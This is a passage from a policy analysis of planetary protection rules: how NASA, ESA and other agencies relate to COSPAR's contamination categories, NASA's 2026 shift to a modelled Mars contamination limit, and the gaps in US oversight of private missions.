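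NPR 8715.24 also had an expiry date, 24 September 2026. NASA does not appear to have renewed or cancelled it by then, and it probably remains in force. In the summer of 2026, NASA posted a notice in the *NODIS Library*, its online collection of directives, saying that it had paused updates during a review of all its rules and that "previously issued directives remain in effect during this period". Expiry dates already meant little in practice, since in May 2026 well over half of the directives in the same series were past theirs and still on the current list, including NASA's rules on range safety and payload safety.

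Five days after the expiry date, Cowing published Isaacman's directive, which orders a return to a probability limit and a review of NASA's planetary protection requirements by December. The directive does not mention NPR 8715.24, so it is unclear how NASA's project managers should reconcile it with that older order.

### ESA, Japan and the other agencies

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a similar chain, but COSPAR's place in it is more explicit. ESA acts for its member states, all of which are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and ESA's planetary protection page explains that its activities must therefore comply with their duties under Article IX. ESA's policy dates from 2007, and its central rule is that "ESA missions shall comply with the COSPAR guidelines" (quoted in Stoll 2026, *2025 ESF MSR study*, a presentation by an ESA safety engineer). Below the policy, a European technical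 standard, ECSS-U-ST-20, turns the guidelines into requirements, which each project adapts to its own mission. In July 2026 ESA added a 156-page handbook on how to verify compliance.

Adapting a requirement can mean changing a number. The 2019 edition of the European standard limits the chance of releasing an unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or more into Earth's environment. *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) describes a requirement for ESA's Earth Return Orbiter, designed to bring back samples from Mars, that covers only particles of 0.05 micrometres or more. The limit on the chance of a release is 1 in a million. So even an agency with a strict rule to follow COSPAR has some discretion over what compliance means for a particular mission.

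ESA applies its policy to every mission that leaves Earth orbit, including space telescopes such as Euclid and Gaia. These telescopes are in Category I, so their teams only have to show that neither the telescope nor its launcher is likely to hit Mars, Europa or Enceladus.

There is much less evidence on other agencies. The 2018 review by the National Academies found that Japanese missions, India's Mars orbiter and some Russian missions had followed COSPAR's guidelines. The review does not describe the internal rules behind that conduct, so it is unclear whether engineers in Japan or India had orders like NASA's or simply made the same choices. India's orbiter also provides little evidence of how its space agency would treat a costly requirement, because an orbiter only has to have a low chance of crashing and does not need a spore count.

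China has had a member on the COSPAR panel since 2018. This shows that the China National Space Administration wants a say in the policy, but not how the agency cleans its landers. The review lists no Chinese mission among those that complied, but it predates China's first Mars landing, in 2021, which would be a much better test of compliance.

The clearest disputed case is Phobos-Grunt, which Russia launched in 2011. Some scientists and lawyers said it violated COSPAR's guidelines and even Article IX of the treaty. The craft never left Earth orbit, so the alleged breach caused no contamination. Departing from the guidelines can therefore attract public criticism, but the review records no heavier penalty.

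### Why do the agencies comply?

NASA and ESA both attribute their requirements to the Outer Space Treaty, presenting COSPAR's guidelines as a way to meet the duty in Article IX to avoid "harmful contamination." The treaty doesn't define that term, so governments have good reason to adopt a definition that other governments already accept. But it cannot explain how the practice began, because NASA had a contamination policy four years before the treaty.

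Having agency staff on the panel might also make compliance easier. Agencies have had formal seats only since 2018, so the seats cannot explain compliance in earlier decades, but agency influence is much older. A NASA official helped write the 1964 limits, and NASA proposed the categories. The 2018 review describes a regular process in which the Space Studies Board advises NASA, NASA adopts the advice, and COSPAR then receives it for possible inclusion in its policy. The Board is also the US national committee for COSPAR. The review found it arguable that the policies of both NASA and COSPAR came "almost exclusively" from the Board.

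The COSPAR policies that NASA complied with, then, often began in the United States, so NASA's record is weaker evidence that COSPAR can restrain a powerful agency. ESA and Japan are better evidence because they had less part in writing the guidelines they followed. Europe has become more influential on icy worlds, however. NASA did little with the Board's 2012 report on them, and a European project took up the subject.

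Joint missions give agencies another reason to comply. Under NASA's order, the lead partner is responsible for a mission's category and for demonstrating compliance, and a partner that wants NASA's help has to take reasonable precautions. An agency that ignored COSPAR could expect difficult negotiations with NASA or ESA, and a shared standard spares both sides from arguing about cleanliness on every mission. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the rules themselves, and the available accounts don't describe an agency that lost a partner over contamination. The pressure would also be weak on a country that can fly missions alone.

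Scientists' interest in clean data better explains the practice. It was the study group's main reason in 1964, and it sometimes leads to stricter limits than COSPAR's. ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, designed to look for life on Mars, has an ultraclean zone with a limit of 0.03 spores per square metre, one ten-thousandth of the average COSPAR allows on a Mars lander. The team wanted to avoid a false positive, and would probably have set a strict limit even without COSPAR.

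But this kind of self-interest does not apply to every mission. ESA sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to demonstrate landing technology. It still held the lander to the Category IVa limits, built and monitored cleanrooms for it and sterilised most of its equipment with heat. Thirteen planetary protection engineers and laboratory technicians worked on the wider mission at various stages. Schiaparelli is some of the best evidence that the guidelines affect conduct, because cleanliness did little to help the lander's own mission. However, ESA did have a later mission to protect, Rosalind Franklin, in the same programme.

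Compliance is also fairly cheap. In January 2026, Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, presented the COSPAR panel with an estimate of the cost. The estimate was based on interviews and project records, and it included staff, facilities, consumables and any changes to a mission's design or operation.

Sinibaldi found that Categories I and II required minimal effort and no specialised staff. JUICE, the Category III mission to Jupiter's moons, needed an extra 0.8 of a full-time post to develop its computer models, and planetary protection accounted for well below 1% of its total cost. For ESA's Mars landers, the estimate was "up to or around 5%" of the mission's cost. Part of Rosalind Franklin's share paid for about 12,205 microbial tests of the rover and its carrier, with around nine engineers and five technicians on the work.

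More than half of the cost of compliance for landers came from building facilities and developing methods, so compliance costs the most for the first mission. For Beagle 2, a British-led lander launched in 2003, the facilities alone may have cost 10–15% of the budget, and its cleanroom was later too small for the ExoMars rover. An agency that already has working cleanrooms can comply more cheaply than a newcomer, which gives established agencies less reason to object to the rules.

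The estimate deserves some caution. ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi from publishing absolute costs, so outsiders cannot check the percentages. Records for older missions were hard to find, and some costs were hidden. Dividing costs between planetary protection and ordinary science also takes some judgement, because a life-detection rover needs clean hardware anyway. Sinibaldi's job creates an interest in the conclusion, and the presentation was meant to test the common belief that planetary protection is expensive. A percentage of the budget may also leave out the slow procedures that NASA's leaders complain about, and the difficulty they describe in applying spore limits to very large or crewed craft.

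The cost argument hardly applies to samples brought back from Mars. Sinibaldi sees no point in separating the cost of planetary protection from the rest of the Earth Return Orbiter's cost, because containment is part of the mission's purpose. Agencies accept this far heavier burden because of the possible danger to Earth.

These reasons reinforce one another, and no one can use the historical record to measure each one separately. The missions with the strongest scientific reasons to be clean were often also joint missions, and they belonged to agencies that had helped shape the rules. Agencies also certify their own missions, so most of the evidence of compliance comes from the organisations that had to comply.

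It also cannot show what agencies would have done without COSPAR. NASA's 1963 policy suggests that the United States would have limited contamination anyway, and ESA might then have copied NASA's limits. The Soviet Union seems less likely to have adopted an American standard during the Cold War, although a Soviet microbiologist helped draft COSPAR's. COSPAR's most likely contribution was to give rival agencies the same categories and numbers. The 2018 review calls COSPAR a "uniquely important forum" for this purpose, but the Academies, which published the review, are the US member of COSPAR.

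## What happens when NASA disagrees with COSPAR?

Disagreements between NASA and COSPAR are better evidence of how much influence COSPAR has than NASA's ordinary compliance is. There have been two in recent years. In 2020 NASA relaxed its rules for the Moon before COSPAR had considered the matter. In 2026 it announced a new approach to Mars while COSPAR was still revising its own.

### The Moon, 2020 to 2021

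In July 2020 NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, issued two interim directives on planetary protection, one for the Moon and one for crewed missions to Mars. In 2019 a NASA review board with members from science and industry had recommended that the agency stop putting whole worlds in a single category. It suggested that parts of the Moon could return to Category I. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines*, NASA did not want to wait for COSPAR's process, which can be long.

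Bridenstine stressed that the directives, which applied only to missions involving NASA, were "not set in stone". COSPAR's president, Lennard Fisk, did not object publicly. He said that NASA had kept him informed and that he looked forward to COSPAR's own review.

COSPAR's panel agreed new lunar rules in April 2021, and the Bureau approved them on 3 June. The text, COSPAR (2021), differs from NASA's directive in several ways:

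| | NASA, July 2020 | COSPAR, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the surface | Category I | Category IIa: brief reports and a list of organic products from the propulsion system |
| Shadowed polar areas | Category II | Category IIb, which also covers the rest of the poles: brief reports and a full organic inventory |
| Apollo and other historical sites | Category II | No special treatment |
| Missions covered | Those with NASA involvement | All, but voluntarily |

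COSPAR accepted NASA's main point, that most of the Moon's surface needs less attention than the poles. It did not accept Category I for any part of the Moon, because exhaust gases can drift to the polar craters from any landing site. The historical sites were outside its remit.

On 24 September 2021, less than four months after the Bureau's decision, NASA cancelled its own lunar directive through *NPR 8715.24*, which tied NASA's categories to COSPAR's policy. But *NPR 8715.24* cited the August 2020 edition of that policy, which still called for a full inventory from every lunar lander. On paper, NASA's lunar rule had been looser than COSPAR's and was now stricter.

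This episode is weak evidence of COSPAR's influence. The two bodies were arguing about whether NASA should file a short report for a lunar lander, and NASA gave up very little by agreeing.

The directive on crewed Mars missions left the rules for robotic craft unchanged, as Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) reported, and promised "risk-informed" guidelines for crews, which NASA would develop with experience from the International Space Station and the Moon. In January 2026, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) listed the directive as cancelled and named no replacement. In another presentation at the same meeting, NASA's planetary protection officers still marked the guidelines for crews "TBD".

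### A new limit for Mars, 2026

In that second presentation, *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) made NASA's case to the COSPAR panel for changing the Mars rules. They wanted missions for which the spore limits are unsuitable to use modelling instead to show that their risk of contaminating Mars is low enough. They also quoted an awkward line from COSPAR's policy, that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars".

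Jared Isaacman, who founded a payments company and commanded two private SpaceX flights, had become NASA's administrator a few weeks earlier, in December 2025. The president had also ordered NASA to prepare for Mars and to foster commercial space companies.

In late August NASA advertised for outside experts to join a team called M-FORCE (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). The team had from September to November to reassess the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive on Mars and grow there. Its work covers Mars orbiters and Category IVa landers, which do not look for present-day life. NASA asked for a "performance-based, probabilistic approach" from the start, so the experts could advise on the numbers in a probabilistic model but had little room to question whether NASA should use one.

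M-FORCE had barely begun when Isaacman's directive appeared on 29 September. It has four main provisions:

- NASA will "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, as a baseline during a wider review.
- Missions that are actively searching for life keep their existing requirements.
- The planetary protection officer must review NASA's requirements for every world it explores and deliver recommendations by December 2026.
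- NASA will consult partners "such as COSPAR as appropriate", while "preserving NASA's aims".

On the same day, COSPAR's panel endorsed a change to its own Mars policy. According to COSPAR's statement, which Cowing reposted, a mission could choose to model its contamination risk and show that it is at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. NASA uses the same number, but the two texts are not equivalent.

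| | Isaacman's directive | COSPAR panel's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Spore limits | To give way to modelling, except for missions seeking life | Stay in the policy as an alternative to modelling |
| Worlds covered | All that NASA explores | Mars |
| Time over which the risk counts | Not stated; the "original" 50-year period is ending | 50 years |
| Next step | Recommendations by December | Approval by the Bureau |

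Isaacman's exception for missions seeking life protects them from their own microbes but not from those left by an earlier, dirtier lander. A US committee cited that risk in 1992 as the reason for keeping all landers clean. The exception also doesn't cover missions to special regions unless they are searching for life, whereas COSPAR applies its strictest limits to missions there whether or not they are searching for life. The directive mentions special regions only as one of the "more conservative measures" that accumulated over the years.

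### How a contamination model works

A spore limit is a rule about the spacecraft. A contamination model is an estimate of what happens to the spacecraft's microbes after launch. NASA's handbook divides the work into stages, which for a Mars lander would go roughly as follows:

1. **Set the target.** The team fixes the event it wants to avoid and the highest acceptable chance of it, here 1 in 10,000 per mission.
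2. **Draw an event tree.** Starting with the microbes aboard at launch, the team maps every route by which one could end up growing on Mars. A normal landing and a crash are separate branches, because a crash can break open parts that would otherwise stay sealed.
3. **Turn the tree into an equation.** Each branch becomes a product of probabilities, and the team adds the branches together.
4. **Estimate each probability.** A hardware model covers how microbes get out of materials. A planetary model covers wind, dust and geology. A biological model covers what kills microbes on the way to Mars and on its surface, and what they would need to grow.
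5. **Check the model.** The team verifies the calculations and tests them against data where it can.
6. **Argue the case.** The team sets out its evidence and assumptions in a document that a reviewer can challenge.

Benardini and colleagues suggest dividing the estimates for missions to icy worlds between two groups, an approach that might also suit Mars. The project team estimates what it controls, such as the craft's reliability, trajectory and cleanliness at launch. NASA's scientists estimate what happens afterwards, such as whether microbes survive and grow. That would stop a project manager from choosing a convenient figure for growth, though NASA would still supply both sets of estimates.

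A simplified example shows why engineers like the approach and why biologists might not. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the spores aboard (an invented figure) reaches the Martian soil alive. The example takes the chance that a spore then grows from the US National Research Council's 1978 estimates, which were 1 in 10 million at the polar caps and at most 1 in 10 billion elsewhere.

| Spores at launch | Spores reaching the soil alive | Risk at the polar caps | Risk elsewhere |
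|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 50 million | 50,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |

A lander that meets today's limit of 500,000 spores passes everywhere. One with a hundred times as many fails at the poles by a factor of 50 but passes easily elsewhere. Under the model, a very large craft could therefore fly without extreme cleaning if it landed away from the poles. But this result depends almost entirely on the Council's subjective estimate for growth. If the true figure away from the poles were 1 in 10 million, the large lander would fail there too.

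COSPAR escaped this dispute in 1984 by replacing the calculation with categories. A modern team would know far more about Mars and could handle uncertainty better, using ranges instead of single figures and testing which assumptions matter most. But the biological evidence is still not settled. *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, a 2026 slide deck by Doran and Olson-Francis, shows that the temperature below which scientists assume nothing from Earth can replicate fell from −20 °C in a 2006 study to −28 °C in 2015, margin included.

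The limit for dryness may also have to move. Scientists measure dryness by water activity, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much water is available to living things, and COSPAR assumes that nothing replicates below 0.5. Doran and Olson-Francis cite a 2026 experiment in which microbes in imitation Martian soil accumulated DNA at 0.34, which may mean they were replicating. The experimenters noted that Mars today never has enough warmth and water at the same time, and their result does not show that microbes would grow there. But it does suggest that a model built in 2015 would have used the wrong limit.

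NASA did not have a finished model when Isaacman issued his directive. In January, Benardini and colleagues had listed an updated Mars model, with new biological and environmental parameters, among NASA's future needs. *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars* (Astrobiology, 2026) advertised an online meeting that was planned to end with proposals for the research such a model might still require. NASA therefore cannot yet show that a Mars lander meets the limit in Isaacman's order, except by making cautious assumptions or counting spores as before.

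### Is 1 in 10,000 the original limit?

Isaacman calls the new limit a return to the one COSPAR set in the 1960s. But Resolution 26 of 1964 applied the number to the chance that a lander carried even one living organism, not to the chance of contamination.

A lander that just meets COSPAR's strictest present limit carries up to 30 spores, so it almost certainly has something alive on board. To meet the 1964 limit in Resolution 26, it would have to be about 300,000 times cleaner. Actually returning to that limit would mean sterilising every Mars lander far more thoroughly than anyone does now.

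Isaacman's description fits COSPAR's next policy better. According to the National Academies, COSPAR switched in 1967 from limiting the organisms aboard a spacecraft to limiting the chance of contaminating a planet. But by 1969 all the spacefaring nations shared a single limit of 1 in 1,000 for each planet. Ten missions that each used a full allowance of 1 in 10,000 would exhaust it. Isaacman's limit applies to each mission separately, with no ceiling on the total, which matters if NASA and private companies intend to send many large landers.

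The closest precedent may be a more recent one, a 2007 recommendation from the National Academies that each mission to a world *other than* Mars should meet a contamination limit of 1 in 10,000. Benardini and colleagues include it in their timeline of such limits, which also has the entry "1964 – COSPAR establishes 10⁻⁴" without stating what the figure limited. Someone drafting the directive from a summary like that could easily have made an honest mistake. Even so, the mistake is convenient because it makes a new, looser rule look like an old, strict one.

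Isaacman also writes that NASA is operating "at the close of the original 50-year" period of biological exploration. According to Doran and Olson-Francis, the period was 20 years in the early 1960s, when scientists expected about 100 missions to Mars in that time, and it later became a rolling 50 years that restarts with each mission. By their count, only about 24 missions have reached the vicinity of Mars and 10 have landed softly. If the period were over, NASA could argue for dropping microbial limits altogether, as it has for the Moon. COSPAR's panel kept the 50 years in its proposal, although Doran and Olson-Francis ask whether it needs revising.

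It isn't clear whether Isaacman wants to raise or lower the probability threshold. He writes that the objective is "to further reduce this threshold", but a lower probability would be a stricter rule, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism of conservative measures in the directive.

### Does COSPAR follow NASA?

There is a good case that COSPAR changes its rules in response. NASA told COSPAR's panel in January 2026 that the Mars rules were inadequate and proposed a modelled limit. Doran and Olson-Francis date the panel's first discussion of the changes to that same meeting, and say the changes were meant to find "creative solutions to accommodate crewed missions". The panel endorsed a modelled limit within nine months. COSPAR's statement refers to a year-long consultation, which may include earlier and more general talks.

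The panel had been more cautious shortly before. In slides for the National Academies in December 2025, COSPAR (2025) listed knowledge gaps that researchers needed to close for robotic missions to Mars, including how microbes die there and how the wind carries them, which are the main inputs to a contamination model. Nothing COSPAR has published suggests that researchers closed these gaps between December and September. The panel could reply that it left the spore limits in place and that a mission choosing to model its risk must deal with the gaps itself, probably by using worst-case assumptions.

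The panel also seems to have more authority over smaller space agencies. The United Arab Emirates proposed Category III for an asteroid mission that will swing past Mars, and the panel approved it in writing in April 2025. Japan's Hayabusa2 team asked the panel to evaluate its proposed categories for two more asteroids. Neither announced its own rule and then asked COSPAR to align with it.

The opposite reading is that COSPAR still influences NASA. Nobody could have forced NASA to withdraw its lunar directive after 2021, but it did. It could have written a Mars rule without consulting COSPAR, but its officers took the idea to the panel eight months before Isaacman acted. Isaacman chose COSPAR's number for his limit and justified it with COSPAR's history, even if he got the history wrong. He also told his staff to keep working with COSPAR. He would have had no reason to do these things if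 he thought COSPAR was irrelevant.

NASA was not alone in wanting a change. The National Academies' planetary protection committee, which advises NASA, wrote in *CoPP Meeting December 2025* (2025) that Mars missions require a "paradigm shift" towards performance-based rules, though it also wanted NASA to close the gaps in knowledge "sufficiently". Other agencies on the panel may also expect to fly large landers. A body may adopt its strongest member's proposal simply because the proposal is good.

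Few scientists outside NASA and COSPAR seem to have commented publicly on the directive, so the scientific objections come mostly from earlier work. The most relevant is the National Academies' 2012 advice against multiplying uncertain factors together. That advice was about icy moons but applies just as well to Mars.

NASA appears to decide when a rule changes and in which direction, while COSPAR has some say over how far. In 2021 COSPAR stopped short of Category I, and NASA accepted the compromise. In 2026 the panel kept the spore limits that Isaacman wants to move away from. That compromise would be harder for NASA to accept, because spore limits cost much more than lunar paperwork and stand in the way of missions that NASA's leaders want to fly.

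Most of the evidence will come from M-FORCE's findings, the COSPAR Bureau's vote on the panel's proposal, and the recommendations that NASA's planetary protection officer is due to give Isaacman by the end of December. None of the three appears to have been made public by early December 2026, though in late October NASA expected M-FORCE's findings "in the coming weeks". *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members, five of them from universities and one a professor of law, under a steering committee of NASA staff.

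If the Bureau approves the proposal and NASA adopts it, including the spore limits as an alternative, COSPAR will still be the body that writes the common text. If the Bureau hesitates and NASA goes ahead anyway, NASA will, for the first time in decades, be flying Mars landers under a rule that COSPAR has not accepted. ESA's own policy requires it to follow COSPAR's guidelines, so it would then have to decide which rule applies to a joint mission.

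## Do the categories bind private space missions?

COSPAR's categories bind a private mission only when a government or a customer makes them a condition of something the company needs, such as a launch, a licence or a contract. Companies that fly for NASA usually have to meet NASA's requirements, and a British company going to the Moon has to show its regulator how it will follow COSPAR's policy. An American company that pays for its own mission faces one pre-launch review, which has no fixed standard for contamination.

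### The gap in American law

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to supervise their companies in space. The US Congress has divided this job among three regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio communications, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth. None of them has clear authority over what a private craft does after launch, including whether it lands on Mars.

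Congress left part of this gap on purpose. *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, quotes a 1997 House committee report that denied the FAA any "authority to license or regulate activities" between the end of a launch and the start of a re-entry. The committee mainly wanted to keep the FAA from regulating re-entry vehicles in orbit, but its wording covers other payloads too.

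In 2018 the National Academies' *The Private Sector and Planetary Protection Policy Development* described this "regulatory gap" as a problem for American compliance with the treaty. It also pointed out that NASA employs the government's planetary protection experts but cannot regulate companies, while the departments that could regulate companies lack those experts. It recommended that Congress give one agency the authority and make sure that the agency used the best available science.

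Congress has not assigned mission authorization to an agency. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), the Obama administration chose the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, but Republicans in Congress preferred Commerce. A bill reflecting that preference almost passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent its own proposal in 2023, just as a House committee was about to consider a very different bill, and the effort stalled again.

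Lawyers also disagree about whether the treaty gives the government anything to enforce against companies. Ground Based Space Matters argues that it does not, for three reasons. Article IX, the treaty's provision on contamination, addresses only states. Even if it did apply to companies, Congress would first have to decide how to weigh science against settlement. And "harmful contamination" need not include microbes, since Congress has told NASA to encourage people to live on Mars.

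The National Academies accept that Article IX addresses states, but argue that Article VI obliges those states to make their companies comply with it. The NASA review board that reported in 2019 heard both views and took no position. The point about microbes is the hardest for COSPAR to answer, because the treaty does not define "harmful contamination".

### How the FAA reviews a payload

The main check on a private mission is the payload review, in which the FAA examines what a commercial rocket will carry. FAA (2019), a set of slides on planetary protection, and The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* describe how it works:

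1. The company sends the FAA a description of the payload, including its owner, size, weight, orbits, hazardous materials and intended operations. It can do this before it has chosen a rocket.
2. The FAA checks whether the payload is exempt. The US government's own payloads are exempt, and another regulator may already cover part or all of a communications or Earth observation satellite.
3. The FAA consults other agencies. The Department of Defense considers national security, the State Department considers foreign policy, and NASA considers the effect on its own programmes. The company can brief the agencies and may have to answer written questions.
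4. The FAA decides whether the launch would jeopardise public health and safety, property, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. It presumes that the answer is no unless the evidence, or a lack of information, raises concerns.
5. A favourable decision goes into the record for the launch licence, and the company must report any later change to what it disclosed.

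COSPAR's policy can enter the review through the test of international obligations, because a mission that caused harmful contamination might put the United States in breach of Article IX. The FAA may request extra information on planetary protection, according to its slides. In 2019 it proposed a rule that would let it request any information it needed to judge a payload against international obligations. But the regulations the slides describe contain no criteria beyond the general tests, and they don't require a contamination category or a spore count.

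NASA can warn the FAA that a mission might spoil a place NASA wants to study, but it cannot approve or reject the mission. The FAA can refuse the launch, but it cannot order a payload owner to follow a nonbinding policy such as COSPAR's.

However, a nonbinding guideline can gain some legal force when a company promises the government it will comply. According to The Space Review, the claim becomes part of the record, and the company must then disclose any material change.

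### Moon Express and the Tesla Roadster

Moon Express, an American company that planned to send a small lander to the Moon, made this kind of promise in 2016. It needed a government decision on a mission that no agency clearly oversaw. In April it asked the FAA for what it called a "mission approval". The request combined standard payload information with voluntary disclosures about the spacecraft, how it would avoid interfering with other craft, and how the company would handle planetary protection.

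Several agencies, including NASA and the State Department, took part in the review. They asked for clarifications, mostly technical. The company's chief executive, Bob Richards, told SpaceNews that "nothing changed in what we submitted". The FAA approved the payload on 20 July, finding no threat to the country's international obligations. Richards said the decision removed the most serious barrier to the mission.

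Moon Express had a strong reason to offer a contamination plan, because a plan helped it get permission. The plan also required little of the company, since the Moon was in Category II, where landers needed only documentation. George Nield, the FAA's head of commercial space, wanted new legislation and called the arrangement a "band-aid fix because the system is broken".

SpaceX offered less information before the first flight of its Falcon Heavy rocket. The National Academies' *Interagency Deliberations Concerning Initial Launch of the Falcon 9 Heavy* (2018) reproduces an account by a NASA planetary protection official, which SpaceX and the FAA approved. NASA reviewed the launch in August 2017, when the papers described the payload and its path only in general terms and did not mention Mars. On 1 December SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, announced on Twitter that the payload would be his Tesla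 Roadster and the destination "Mars orbit".

NASA then asked SpaceX and the FAA how the company planned to address planetary protection. SpaceX replied that the mission did not include a flyby, an orbiter or a lander. According to the account, neither NASA's policy nor COSPAR's covers a spacecraft that does not encounter another world. NASA still used the limited data it received to project the car's path, but it could not turn the results into a standard probability of hitting Mars.

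On 22 January 2018 NASA told the FAA that it could not confirm that probability, but that SpaceX's information implied consistency with international guidelines. The FAA issued the licence on 2 February. Four days later the rocket sent the car into an orbit that crosses Mars's orbit.

This was a generous reading of the guidelines, since ESA makes even its space telescope teams show that a collision with Mars is unlikely. The official account also argues for projecting such paths over several decades, citing a spent Apollo 12 rocket stage that seemed to be a new asteroid when it turned up near Earth in 2002. The chance that the car will ever hit Mars may well be tiny, but the FAA issued a licence without a numerical estimate of it. The National Academies' committee learned of these consultations only after releasing its report, so it studied the regulatory gap without knowing what the agencies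 had done in the most prominent recent case.

### Beresheet's undeclared passengers

The Israeli organisation SpaceIL built the lunar lander Beresheet. SpaceX launched it from the United States in 2019, so it went through an FAA payload review. Ground Based Space Matters obtained the result through a freedom of information request. SpaceIL had described its mission as Category II under NASA's system, and it disclosed its hazardous materials and its plans to take pictures and magnetic measurements. The FAA also mentioned plans to monitor SpaceIL before launch to verify that it carried out "contamination control measures".

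The review did not cover the tardigrades on board, microscopic animals that can survive drying out. The Arch Mission Foundation, which supplied the lander with an archive called the Lunar Library, had included them without telling SpaceIL or, apparently, the FAA. The public learned about them after Beresheet crashed on the Moon.

Carrying the tardigrades may not have broken COSPAR's policy, which sets no limit on the microbes a lunar lander may carry. An essay in The Space Review leaves that question to the authorities and focuses on disclosure. The holder of a launch licence must keep the application accurate, and anyone who knowingly conceals a material fact from the government may be committing a federal offence. On this view, the foundation made a decision that belonged to regulators. The essay was published while the facts were still emerging, and it describes a possible breach but no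 penalty.

The case shows that the review is weak in practice because it depends on what companies and their suppliers disclose, whereas on a NASA mission the planetary protection officer tests the hardware independently. The review's legal basis is weak too. Ground Based Space Matters doubts that the FAA had any authority to examine planetary protection, because the subject is not on the agency's list of required information. SpaceIL may have answered voluntarily, but a company with more to lose could refuse and challenge the FAA in court.

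### SpaceX's plans for Mars

Lunar missions are an easy test because COSPAR asks little of them. A private Mars landing would be a much harder test, and SpaceX has the most ambitious plans to land there. Its page *Mars & Beyond* describes a city of more than one million people, with several thousand Starships delivering millions of tonnes of cargo. On the same page, SpaceX offers cargo flights to the Martian surface "no earlier than 2028", at $100 million per metric ton.

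SpaceX's immediate priority is now the Moon. Musk wrote in a post on 8 February 2026, quoted in The Space Review, that the company had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* cites repeated Starship failures and the company's obligation to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon.

Mars remains SpaceX's long-term aim. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, the company describes a lunar settlement as a "stepping stone to establishing a civilization on Mars", as quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. But when listing the risks for investors, it warned that settlements on the Moon and Mars might never be profitable, as Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

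*Mars & Beyond* does not mention contamination, though SpaceX may have unpublished plans. A Starship that landed on Mars would fall into COSPAR's Category IV, whose spore limits are hard for such a large craft to meet. A city of a million people would spread microbes on Mars no matter how clean the spacecraft were.

American law does not clearly require SpaceX to follow Category IV on its own missions. The FAA would have to decide whether an uncleaned Starship jeopardised the country's international obligations, and it would presumably ask NASA. Isaacman's directive of September 2026 applies to NASA, not to companies. But if NASA relaxes its own limits, its advisers will struggle to recommend that the FAA hold a company to stricter ones. In 2018 the National Academies recommended the same planetary protection requirements for government and private missions to Mars, and Isaacman's approach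 could achieve that by loosening the rules for both.

### The voluntary certificate of 2026

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose a way of authorising space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. The department's Office of Space Commerce published a draft that December and a revised plan, *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5*, in March 2026. The revised plan proposes a "Space Commerce Certification" for each mission, which would cover activities such as satellite servicing, lunar landings and mining on the Moon.

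Companies would apply only if they wanted to, at no charge. The department would presume approval and decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. It could refuse only if:

- the applicant was unlikely or unable to keep its commitments
- the mission was likely to harm national security
- the mission was likely to put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage its foreign relations
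- the mission was likely to create unacceptable dangers to space operations or the public

In the last three cases, the department would first have to consider whether conditions on the certificate could solve the problem.

The proposal does not mention planetary protection or COSPAR. An agency worried about contamination could invoke international obligations, but it would have to show in writing that the risk was "specific and compelling", that its proposed condition would work, that the government could not already deal with the risk, and that no less restrictive measure would do. This would be difficult for forward contamination because scientists still disagree about how likely microbes are to grow on Mars.

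NASA's role would also be narrow. Under the proposal, NASA could suggest conditions to protect the safety of the government's own space operations, while the State Department would handle international obligations. Commerce could ask other agencies to review matters of particular interest to them, so NASA's planetary protection officers might still be consulted, but the proposal does not guarantee it.

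The certificate could strengthen supervision in other ways. A certified company would have to keep its commitments after launch, report material changes and perhaps submit periodic statements. Commerce could revoke the certificate of a company that did not, and the FAA might then be able to take enforcement action. Unlike the payload review, certification would give the government some control over a craft after it had left Earth. The Office of Space Commerce's *SCC “Frequently Asked Questions”* adds that a certificate would probably include "recommended best practices" for the mission. These could include COSPAR's guidelines, though only as recommendations.

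The scheme is at an early stage. In August 2026 the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to take part, and in November it chose four for a pilot, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*. It has also published a draft application form for comment. The FAA and the FCC keep their powers and can decide whether to accept a certificate in place of their own checks. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the scheme may therefore increase the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. Members of Congress from both parties have left open whether the country still needs a law.

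### Contracts with NASA

NASA can bind companies more firmly as a customer than the FAA can as a regulator. When NASA supports a private mission, its contract typically requires the company to implement NASA's planetary protection measures, according to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2020). A company that breaks these terms risks losing payment and future work, so it has a reason to comply even if it does not care about the science.

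The contract covers only the mission that NASA is supporting. SpaceX is building a version of Starship to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon, and NASA can write contamination measures into the contract. If SpaceX sent another Starship to Mars at its own expense, those terms would not apply, and its engineers could follow the company's own rules.

These contracts also bind contractors to NASA's measures, and only indirectly to COSPAR's. The difference hardly matters while the two match, but if NASA adopts a looser rule for Mars, its contractors can follow that rule too.

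### The British licence

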